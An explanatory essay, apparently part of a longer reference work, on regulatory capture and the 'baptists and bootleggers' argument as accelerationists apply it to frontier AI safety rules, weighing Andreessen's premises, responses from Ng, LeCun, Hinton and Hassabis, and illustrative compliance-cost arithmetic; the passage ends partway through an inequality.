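# Regulatory capture as the accelerationist objection to AI safety rules

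## What do "regulatory capture" and "baptists and bootleggers" mean?

Regulatory capture occurs when a law or regulator comes to put the regulated industry's interests ahead of the public's. Economists developed the idea by studying airlines, railways, truckers and the licensed professions. Since 2023 it has also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because some of the companies building the most powerful AI systems have asked governments to regulate them. Opponents of such rules reply that established firms are asking for protection from competition, while people with sincere fears about AI supply the respectable reasons. They call this alliance "baptists and bootleggers", a term that also comes from economics.

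These opponents are mostly accelerationists, who believe that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that governments should regulate it little. They object mainly to rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Such rules usually apply only above a threshold of training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model), spending or revenue. The strictest of these rules is licensing, which forbids anyone to develop or release a model without prior official approval. Other fields already use licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on managing the risks of these models, cites the approvals that American authorities require for airports, power plants, banks and drugs.

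An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, here usually one of the leading AI developers. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These models come up often in this dispute, partly because they compete with what the incumbents sell and partly because a developer cannot take the parameters back after publishing them.

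### Stigler on who gets regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists had long tended to assume that governments regulate to protect the public, and that rules which hurt the public are either mistakes or accepted for the sake of some other goal. Stigler allowed that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, plainly hurt the industries they cover, but he thought them exceptional. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, although most people now associate the two.

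Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which firms lack. An industry might use that power to obtain cash, suppress substitutes (as butter producers would like to do with margarine), fix prices, or keep new rivals out. Keeping rivals out is often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but the existing refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refiner. A licensing requirement avoids this problem by making it a crime to practise without a licence. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled entry to the American airline business, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

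Regulatory capture can persist in a democracy because the public's losses are spread thinly while the industry's gains are concentrated. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $5 a year and brings each of five firms $100 million. No consumer will spend a day studying the rule, let alone campaigning against it, to save $5. Each firm gains far more than it would spend on lobbyists, lawyers and campaign contributions. The firms also find it easier to act together, since everyone in a large group is tempted to let others do the work. According to an essay in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers overcome this temptation better than the public does. Stigler argued that elections don't correct the imbalance, because a politician who refuses favours to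 ten industries makes ten well-funded enemies, and the voters who mildly opposed each favour aren't grateful enough to keep that politician in office.

The logic is stronger than the evidence Stigler offered for it. He showed that in the early 1930s American states set looser weight limits on trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where railways ran longer hauls and so feared trucks less, and where the roads were better. Those factors explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But road quality is a public concern as much as a private one, so lawmakers may have set stricter limits to stop heavy trucks from breaking up bad roads. When he tried to predict how early each state licensed various occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust".

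Stigler also argued that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, which complicates the picture of rules that serve the biggest firms. Under the oil quota, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest could import only 3.8 per cent. His theory therefore predicts rules that favour firms already in an industry over firms outside it. Whether the leading firms gain at the expense of the others depends on the rule.

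### Yandle on why the public applauds

Stigler's account better explains why an industry would want a rule than why other people would campaign for it. In 1976, Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed other federal agencies' proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but, as he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he found that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

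His explanation used the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists, members of a Protestant denomination, lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed legal competitors one day a week. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) describes what each group contributes. The baptists make a public case that politicians can openly support, while the bootleggers stay out of sight and spend part of their expected profits on politics. The baptists also help police the law at no cost to the bootleggers, by complaining if enforcement slackens. Yandle held that a lasting regulation needs both moral appeals and campaign money.

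This can work without a conspiracy, since the preacher and the bootlegger can each lobby for private reasons and never meet. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that applies the theory to AI, grants that many AI safety advocates are sincere. It adds that such alliances "need not be cynical" on the industry side either, since people in a firm may share the advocates' worries. But it argues that the resulting rules still tend to burden small firms and newcomers.

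That makes the theory hard to refute, because it predicts both sincere advocates and an absence of meetings. Yandle's claim that bootleggers care about a rule's details is easier to check. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sunday but not a ban on drinking it. In environmental law, he pointed to standards that are stricter for new plants than for existing ones. An observer can therefore learn more from the version of a rule that a company backs, and the amendments it asks for, than from the company's general enthusiasm for regulation.

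The analogy fits AI companies imperfectly. A bootlegger is outside the law and pays nothing to comply with a Sunday ban, whereas an AI developer that lobbies for a safety rule will normally have to obey it. The developer profits only if the rule costs its rivals more than it costs the developer, or keeps some of them out altogether. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. (The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who applied the phrase to AI in 2023, told the story about national Prohibition instead of Sunday closing, as Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*.)

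### What would prove capture

"Capture" has a wide and a narrow definition, and much of the argument over AI depends on which is meant. *Regulatory Capture*, a 2006 review of the research by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, gives both. In the wide sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The review covers several routes to influence besides money, including industry jobs for former regulators, pressure, and supplying information that officials lack. Under the wide definition, any lobbying that works is capture. That is a legitimate use of the word, but it means that a rule can be captured by a company without being a bad rule.

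The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the Harvard Business School professor David Moss wanted something more demanding. Their complaint was with a habit they traced to Stigler, who had written that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Every regulation leaves somebody better off, so anyone who reasons this way will find a culprit every time. Under the test that Carpenter and Moss (2014) set out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a person who alleges capture has to do three things:

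- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or benefited from the regulator's decision, is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would come to see things the railways' way. The letter shows only that one interested lawyer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof. Writers have also long blamed incumbent broadcasters for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal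 in 1927 to widen the broadcast band. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same book, reports that a closer study found essentially no evidence for this, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the refusal.

The test separates capture from ordinary lobbying and from sound rules that happen to suit large firms. A company that testifies, comments on drafts and pays for advertisements is trying to influence policy, but there is no capture if the policy it wants is also what the public needs, or if nobody listens. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, discussed a rule of the second kind, the American requirement that drug makers prove their products safe and effective. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relates his point that such a rule may do good on balance and still cost money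 that big firms can find more easily than small innovators. The damage to competition is real and should count in deciding whether the rule is worth having, but it can happen without anyone planning it. Much of what accelerationists say about AI rules could hold in this milder form even if every charge of bad faith failed.

One of Yandle's own cases shows how hard the stricter test is to meet. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging, to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's first-quarter earnings rose 81 per cent in a year, to $86.6 million. It had also hired biologists to look for owl habitat, though not on its own land. This is good evidence that Weyerhaeuser had a motive,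 gained a lot and made some effort. It doesn't show whether the closures were bad for the public, or whether the courts would have decided differently if Weyerhaeuser had done nothing.

The test has drawbacks. Firms rarely write down an intention to harm the public, and Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss some real capture, though they think finding capture where there is none is far more common at present. The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed. That works for judging an agency but helps little when the dispute is over whether to pass a statute, as it often is with AI. Research on capture in general is also more limited than the fame of the idea suggests. Dal Bó called evidence on its causes and consequences "scarce" in 2006, and Moss and Carpenter thought that was still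 broadly true in 2014.

Even if capture is proven, whether to repair or abolish the rule depends on how much harm the capture does. In Moss and Carpenter's formula, B is a rule's benefits, K its costs, C the further loss from capture, and η the minimum net benefit that makes a rule worth having. Capture is weak if B − K − C is at least η, and strong if it is less. With benefits of 100, costs of 40 and a minimum of zero, capture that wastes 30 still leaves the public 30 better off than with no rule, so it makes sense to repair the rule. If capture wastes 70 instead, the public is 10 worse off, and it makes sense to abolish the rule or start again. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but this is a judgement from mostly American case studies, not a measured rate.

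### Keeping rivals out, or keeping rules weak

Regulatory capture can take two opposite forms. Entrenching capture, which Stigler studied, produces rules that keep competitors out. Weakening capture blocks, delays or dilutes rules that the industry dislikes. Carpenter and Moss call these "entry-barrier" and "corrosive" capture. Accelerationists allege entrenching capture. If an AI company quietly lobbies to soften a safety bill, that may well be a scandal, but it is poor evidence that safety bills serve AI companies, and the natural remedy is a firmer rule.

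Moss and Carpenter judge that capture that weakens rules is now probably considerably more common than capture that creates barriers to entry. This may be partly because it is easier to organise. Lighter rules save money for nearly every firm in an industry, while a barrier to entry protects some firms and hurts others. *Bank Lobbying* (2019), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Igan and Lambert, reviewed recent research on banks and found it consistent with capture that reduces support for tighter rules. A common method is preemption, in which a federal law or regulator overrides state laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies used it to exempt the lenders they supervised from state mortgage laws. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator partly because of the danger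 of capture, notes that large technology firms have often used existing regulatory structures to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers.

The same law can be softened by industry and still burden small firms disproportionately. In *Law Proofing the Future*, which argues against writing special laws for new technologies, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) uses the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 as his example of capture. Legislators rushed the act through to head off a ballot initiative on privacy, relying partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened its requirements. Small firms still faced a disproportionate share of the compliance costs, according to the state's own assessment. Dickinson treats the softening and the uneven burden as parts of one pattern, though he grants that nobody need have acted in bad faith and that the act expanded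 users' rights. But the industry had to lobby for the softening, whereas almost any privacy law would have burdened small firms more, presumably including the ballot measure that the act replaced.

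## What is the accelerationist argument, and who makes it?

Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the accelerationist argument in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups. Most of the essay is about the good he expects AI to do and why people fear it anyway, with only a short section on regulation.

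Andreessen's baptists are people who believe that AI threatens human existence, and he accepts that they are sincere ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from startups and open-source competitors. The two groups can overlap, because Andreessen adds that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. He points to universities, think tanks, activist groups and the media. One of his links leads to a Stanford report, but the writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, objects that the Stanford researchers found many benefits in AI as well as causes for concern.

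Andreessen predicts that the bootleggers will win, because they are cynical operators and the baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger. Confino reported that, on a podcast that summer, Andreessen said he expected a barrier in AI, where a company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", former officials on its staff, and the patience to work through compliance checklists. A spokesperson for a16z declined to say which big companies he had in mind.

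Although Andreessen warns of a cartel, he thinks large AI companies should be allowed to build as fast and aggressively as they can, so long as governments don't shield them from competition. He wants startups to have the same freedom, without government help and without having to compete against protected rivals. He also wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He expects competition to spread the benefits, because greedy vendors in an open market will cut prices until nearly everyone can afford the product.

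### The argument in five premises

Andreessen does not set his case out formally, but it comes down to five premises:

1. The leading AI developers would profit from barriers that keep competitors out.
2. Safety rules for frontier models create such barriers.
3. People who sincerely fear AI supply the public justification for the rules.
4. In coalitions of this kind, the version of the rule that passes is usually the one the companies want.
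5. The risks are too small or too speculative to justify what the rules would cost.

The conclusion is that governments should not adopt these rules.

Premises 1 to 4 are about who gains and what the law will look like. Someone could accept all four, believe that AI might kill millions of people, and still want a law. That person would have good reason to exempt small developers, keep compliance costs low and watch who staffs the regulator. Under Moss and Carpenter's formula, a rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 40 is still worth having if capture wastes another 30. With benefits of only 20, the same rule would leave the public 50 worse off. The first four premises help to estimate the loss from capture, but only the fifth is about whether the benefits are nearer 100 or 20, so without it the argument is only a reason to design the law carefully.

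One way around premise 5 is to strengthen premise 4 and claim that a captured rule would deliver no safety at all. Andreessen leans towards this claim when he writes that the bootleggers use the baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", but his only evidence is Dodd-Frank. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), a later a16z essay, adds that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since the act passed. Neither fact shows that the act caused the change, or that it failed to make banking safer. Premise 4 also fits poorly with Moss and Carpenter's judgement that industries now weaken rules more often than they turn them into barriers. The companies' preferred version may well win and be a weak rule that keeps nobody out.

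But if premise 5 is true, the rules are a bad idea even if no company ever wanted them. The capture story then serves instead to explain why people inside the industry keep calling their own product dangerous. A profit motive gives listeners a reason to discount those warnings.

So the argument depends heavily on the fifth premise, which Andreessen defends differently for different risks. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error, because software is not alive and did not evolve through billions of years of conflict. He also complains that people who fear this offer no testable hypothesis. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Ben Thompson asked what hypothesis supported Andreessen's own view. Andreessen replied that existing systems were not seizing control of their computers. He said he would worry if an AI built its own chip plants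 or hired a hitman to kill him. Those are real tests, but a government that waited for them would learn that it needed a rule only after the harm had started.

Andreessen finds it absurd that a system could be brilliant and still want only to make paperclips, a standard example among people who worry about AI. Yet he expects systems to be brilliant and have no drives at all. Thompson, who mostly agrees with Andreessen, also wondered whether this expectation was the same kind of argument as the one Andreessen rejects.

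Andreessen is more moderate on misuse. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but argues that the harmful acts are already crimes and that defenders can use AI too. He made a similar point in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), arguing that because a drug designed by AI needs the same official approval as any other drug, regulators can police the use and leave the technology alone. Here premise 5 means that less burdensome remedies exist, which people can check one use at a time. It is least convincing for a biological attack, where punishing the attacker afterwards does not undo the harm and protection depends on having defences ready.

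According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the policy analyst Dean Ball warns that premature regulation could lock in institutions captured by AI interests, and in 2024 Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. In 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53, after being impressed by new "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The two bills were not identical, so his change of position isn't a clean test, but it fits the idea that premise 5 decides the matter.

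### Ng, LeCun, Gurley and Howard

In 2023, several other well-known figures accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, but disagreed with Andreessen about the companies' motives and the remedy.

Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, a deep-learning research team, and taught Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, at Stanford. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him as saying that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". This goes further than Andreessen, whose companies mostly exploit a fear that other people already have. Ng was milder in a letter to readers that autumn, The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. He did not doubt that many worried people were sincere, but he thought others had money to gain, and he objected to lobbyists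 who wanted governments to require licences for large models. (Altman had proposed licensing to the Senate that May.)

Ng also wants more regulation than Andreessen does. In his December 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng warned that licensing and burdensome reporting rules would "pull up the ladder" behind the large companies. But he asked for rules on applications such as medical devices and self-driving cars, with heavier duties for services that reach more people, and for mandatory transparency from the largest platforms. Those duties would fall mainly on incumbents, so they would do little to keep new companies out. Andreessen, by contrast, wrote that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that wasn't already illegal.

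Ng opposes regulating a model by its size. He compares this to regulating electric motors by horsepower, even though a 2-horsepower or a 100-horsepower motor could drive an armed drone. The comparison works only if a model's size is a poor guide to how much damage it could help someone do, which supporters of compute thresholds deny.

Ng is one of the few people on his side who have put numbers on premise 5. He gave a leading AI system less than a 0.1 per cent chance of going rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity, other AI systems less than a 1 per cent chance of failing to catch it, and the rogue system less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining the means to kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a risk of less than one in 10 million over a century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each estimate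 is ten times too low, the risk is up to one in 10,000, and a fairly expensive rule begins to look worthwhile.

Ng's view of the risks has since changed, at least for cyberattacks. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), he still accused big AI companies of citing danger to block open-source rivals, and he backed federal preemption of state laws that limit AI development. Then Anthropic's Mythos model proved much better than its predecessors at finding security holes in software. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), Ng called this "a legitimate risk" and accepted a White House order on frontier models as a reasonable compromise. The order sets up a framework for developers to share models with the government voluntarily. Ng still thinks no regulation is often better than too much. He cites the American states that require hundreds of hours of training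 to braid hair for money, a trade with small but real hygiene risks.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, named the people he was accusing, which a16z would not do. In a post that DailyAI reproduces, he wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* quotes his view that some of these leaders are "genuinely worried" but also have an "unwarranted superiority complex", which leads them to think that they can be trusted with AI and the public can't. In LeCun's version, the same executive can be both baptist and bootlegger. That is psychologically more believable than Andreessen's account of cynical bootleggers, but it makes capture harder to prove under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires that the industry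 meant to shift policy away from the public interest.

LeCun worries about power as much as prices. He argued that if regulation kills open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China will control people's "entire digital diet". He accepts rules on products, including driver-assistance systems, but opposes rules on research and development, especially limits on computing power.

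Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, made his case in a talk on regulatory capture at the All-In Summit in September 2023. He drew mainly on the history of other industries, such as telecoms and health care, and warned that AI was heading the same way. His version of the argument therefore depends mostly on premises 2 and 4, and he said much less about whether AI is dangerous.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, came closest to making an argument that doesn't need premise 5. In July 2023 he published "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment", an essay against the licensing ideas in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Howard allowed that AI might become extremely powerful, but argued that this would make it worse for a few companies and governments to keep the full models to themselves. Instead of relying on premise 5, he compared the harm that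 many people might do with open models to the harm that a few might do with closed ones. This is a serious argument, but someone who thinks attackers will outpace defenders can make the same comparison and reach the opposite conclusion.

The charge of capture also comes from people who are not seeking less regulation. In a post quoted by Business Insider, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, wrote that Big Tech uses a "quasi-religious ideology" of existential risk to promote its products and strengthen its position. She and others complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as copyright theft and lost jobs, which is not an argument for leaving the companies alone.

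### Hinton and Hassabis reply

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, had left Google in May 2023. He told Ng that his departure was a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory", because he had left to speak freely about the threat from AI.

This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear. It doesn't count against premise 3, which leads us to expect sincere advocates, and LeCun promptly described Hinton as one. He told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research and open models. But Hinton's resignation is relevant to premise 5, because it removes the easiest reason for ignoring him. Andreessen gave another reason in the Stratechery interview. He said that nuclear physicists were excellent at physics but had terrible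 judgement about its effects on society, so inventing a technology doesn't qualify anyone to forecast its consequences. If so, the same caution should apply to Andreessen, an engineer turned investor, when he forecasts that AI will save the world. Thompson put roughly this to him, and Andreessen replied that he was one voice among many and was arguing for humility and gradual steps.

Hassabis was in a weaker position, since he still ran one of the accused companies. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* reports that he told CNBC Google DeepMind was not trying to achieve regulatory capture. An executive who was seeking it would have denied it too, so the denial is weak evidence. According to DailyAI, he separated near-term problems such as misinformation and bias from misuse by malicious people and from the longer-term risks of more general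 AI. He also wanted discussion of superintelligent systems to start early. His account of the risks is more useful than his denial, because other people can assess it without trusting him.

Exaggerating AI's danger is less obviously profitable than the accusers assume. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) observes that portraying AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, suggests that only a few companies can build it safely. That helps those companies raise money, but it is a frightening way to sell a product to consumers.

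### From motive to merit

Andreessen concedes that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. A few paragraphs later he questions the baptists' motives anyway, comparing some of them to a cult. He is right to make the concession, since seat-belt manufacturers gained from laws that required seat belts, and the belts still saved lives.

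A company's motive affects how much weight its endorsement deserves. Suppose a leading lab would endorse 90 per cent of good safety rules and 80 per cent of bad ones, because both kinds hold back its rivals. Someone who thinks a rule is equally likely to be good or bad, and then learns that the lab supports it, should raise the probability that it is good only to 53 per cent. The endorsement is very weak evidence for the rule. It would be evidence against the rule only if the lab were more likely to endorse bad rules than good ones. If the lab would endorse 90 per cent of bad rules and 60 per cent of good ones, the probability should fall to 40 per cent. Accelerationists often argue as if this last case were the normal one, and premise 4 is their reason. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. That accusation also needed evidence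 about what Anthropic was asking for.

By the same reasoning, support for regulation from trailing companies should count for more, since a barrier would hurt them. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, a November 2023 response to the capture charge, points out that even challengers were asking governments to intervene.

Knowing a company's motives helps most in judging the details of the rules it proposes. Legislators can't check every clause of a technical law, and the companies that know the most about AI will offer to help draft it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had all published plans for regulating frontier models. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release. Hassabis wants a standards body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees, with voluntary reviews at first. Altman wants an American-led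 international forum that certifies companies and countries. Their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, and most startups don't. This suggests being particularly suspicious of the parts about who pays the testers, who writes the standards and which developers must apply, though it doesn't settle whether any of the plans is good.

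The people making the objection also have money at stake. A venture firm that owns shares in AI startups profits when those startups face fewer rules. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, and LeCun worked there. Meta was giving away open models while its rivals sold access to closed ones. Ng's AI Fund invests in AI companies. Jacobs complains that Andreessen never examines his own motives, though he grows richer as AI succeeds. Thompson opened his interview by admitting that he is wary of venture capitalists as guests because they tend to "talk their book", meaning promote whatever they have invested in. a16z publishes essays and, according to McCune, has built a policy and political programme to stand up for "builders and innovators".

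Yandle's theory also applies to opponents of the rules. Programmers and academics who sincerely believe in open software make the moral case, and investors pay for much of the politics. If premises 1 to 4 are a reason to distrust safety rules, similar premises are a reason to distrust the campaign against them. The details to watch are also predictable: broad exemptions for startups and open models, little liability for developers, and federal preemption that puts little in place of the state laws. Andreessen's demand for no regulatory barriers "whatsoever" to open source deserves the same suspicion as a licensing scheme drafted by OpenAI. His plan does contain one item that goes against his interest, the refusal of government assistance for startups, and he deserves some credit for it.

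## How can a safety rule protect incumbents, and has it happened in other industries?

Premise 2 of the accelerationist argument, that safety rules create barriers to entry, is the easiest to check outside AI. Governments have regulated airlines, drugs and personal data for long enough that economists can study which firms left the market, which never entered, and what the remaining firms paid. The results vary a lot with the type of rule, because a rule can hold rivals back in at least six ways.

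### How a rule becomes a barrier

The simplest way a safety rule can protect incumbents is by imposing fixed costs. A developer that has to write a safety plan, test its model for dangerous capabilities and pay an auditor may spend about the same amount whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A larger company can spread that cost over more sales.

Companies that oppose a safety rule can come to like it once they have paid to comply. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi's observation that large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust after they had complied, presumably because any newcomer would have to make the same investment. So a company's position on a bill can be a poor guide to who will benefit from the law ten years later.

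If a developer needs approval before releasing a model, delay matters as well as cost. A startup with one product and a year's cash may not survive a six-month review, while a large company can rely on income from its other products. But if a rule covers only the most capable models, delay also hurts the leading company, which has to wait for approval to release its new model while its rivals keep selling older ones.

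Official discretion adds uncertainty to the delay. If a law allows a release only when the developer has "adequate" safeguards, an official has to decide what is adequate. That official will get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for turning away a harmless startup, so well-known applicants are the safer choice. Vague definitions can also favour incumbents, even when no licence is required. Dickinson reports that early drafts of California's privacy act defined personal information so broadly that they threatened many smaller advertising-technology firms, yet left dominant platforms room to argue that their own practices fell outside the law. Large platforms can also better afford the lawyers to make that argument.

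The content of a standard can itself protect incumbents. Dickinson argues that dominant technology firms often promote standards that mirror what they already do, under names such as "best practices" or "responsible tech", knowing that rivals with different designs or less money will struggle to follow. An AI standard might, for example, require a large in-house team that tries to make the model misbehave. A company that already has such a team pays almost nothing extra. This is hard to distinguish from good regulation, because a sensible regulator would also begin with methods that someone has tried. One clue is whether the standard sets a result or a method. If it sets how well a model must resist misuse, a rival can find a cheaper way to comply.

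Open-weight developers have a different problem, which money may not solve. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this to copies that strangers have downloaded. A law that requires lasting control over every copy therefore bans open release, whatever the developer's size. This lack of control is also why someone worried about misuse would want such a law. Developers may also hold back because they fear being sued over what strangers do. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, lists this fear among the main criticisms of SB 1047. Open-weight developers can, however, meet a duty to test a model before publishing it.

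The last route is regulators' dependence on the industry for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that regulators know so much less than the firms that they find it hard not to defer. Dickinson describes two gaps. Agencies struggle to hire specialists, and the American government's own auditors reported "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in April 2025. Even an agency with good engineers won't know how users behave or how a company weighs one risk against another, because that knowledge stays inside the company. After California's privacy act passed, large technology firms commented on the draft regulations, paid for white papers and hired former officials to run their compliance departments, and regulators relied on the firms to explain what the law would do. This dependence gives incumbents a say in how officials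 use their discretion and write their standards. It doesn't shut anyone out by itself, and incumbents may use their influence to weaken the rules for everybody.

Thomas Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, calls AI safety "a field with enormous potential" for capture. Dickinson, citing Metcalf, lists three features that make AI especially prone to it: the technology changes fast, the industry knows much more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These features explain well why officials would rely on the companies, and Stigler expected small groups of rich firms to organise well. But they would also help firms that want weaker rules. Rapid change can also undermine a barrier to entry, since a standard that fits today's leading models may be irrelevant to whatever a newcomer builds in three years. Metcalf warns about where capture is likely, but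 showing that it has happened would take evidence about particular rules.

### What a $2 million rule costs

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue for three imaginary companies, with and without an exemption for companies under $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
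| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | 10% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company's burden is 2,500 times the largest company's as a share of revenue. A 10 per cent charge could easily turn a viable startup into a failing one. With the exemption, the startup pays nothing, and the heaviest burden falls on the company that has just reached the line. It pays 100 times the share that the giant pays, but 0.4 per cent of revenue is unlikely to drive it out of business. (California's SB 53 uses a $500 million revenue line for its heavier duties.)

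The exemption matters more as the rule gets more expensive. If the law cost $50 million a year, the company at the line would pay 10 per cent of its revenue, as the startup did before. It might delay growing past the line, or sell itself to a larger company that already pays the cost. So an exemption protects the smallest firms well but can leave a medium-sized challenger with a heavy cost, and incumbents may worry about that challenger most.

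Real compliance costs also grow with a company's size, because a larger developer has more models to test and more users to monitor. Let F be the fixed cost, R the company's revenue and v the variable cost as a share of revenue. The total cost as a share of revenue is F/R + v. If F is $2 million and v is 0.5 per cent, a startup with $20 million in revenue pays 10.5 per cent, and a giant with $50 billion pays 0.504 per cent, or $252 million a year. The startup's share is still about 21 times the giant's, but it would be 2,500 times as large if v were zero, as people assume when they say that a rule "costs the same for everyone".

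For companies that want to train frontier models, all these sums look small beside the cost of computing. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a March 2024 projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. SB 1047 set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic reportedly trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with slightly less computation than that for a few tens of millions of dollars. A $2 million compliance bill would be 1.3 per cent of the 2024 figure and 6.5 per cent of the 2029 one.

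Those prices are for a fixed amount of computation, but developers who want the most capable model buy more computing as it gets cheaper. They also pay for researchers, failed experiments and the machines that serve customers. There is no reliable public estimate of what it costs to reach the frontier in late 2026. If, for illustration, it costs $1 billion, an extra $2 million adds 0.2 per cent. A startup that can't raise the $1 billion couldn't compete at the frontier even without the law, so paperwork is an unconvincing explanation for why there are so few frontier developers.

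If a law's compute threshold never changes, the law will cover smaller companies as training gets cheaper. A model that cost $155 million to train when the law passed may cost $31 million five years later. A fixed compliance cost that was trivial for the companies first covered becomes noticeable for the newcomers. Lawmakers can avoid this by raising the threshold or adding a test based on spending, but a spending test may exempt a model that is just as dangerous but cheaper to make.

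### When the incumbent comes out ahead

A cost that hurts rivals more than the incumbent still hurts the incumbent. The incumbent gains only if the extra profit from excluding or weakening rivals is greater than its own compliance and liability costs. If P is that extra profit, C the incumbent's compliance cost, including any delay to its own products, and L the amount it expects to pay in liability, it needs

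P > C + L.

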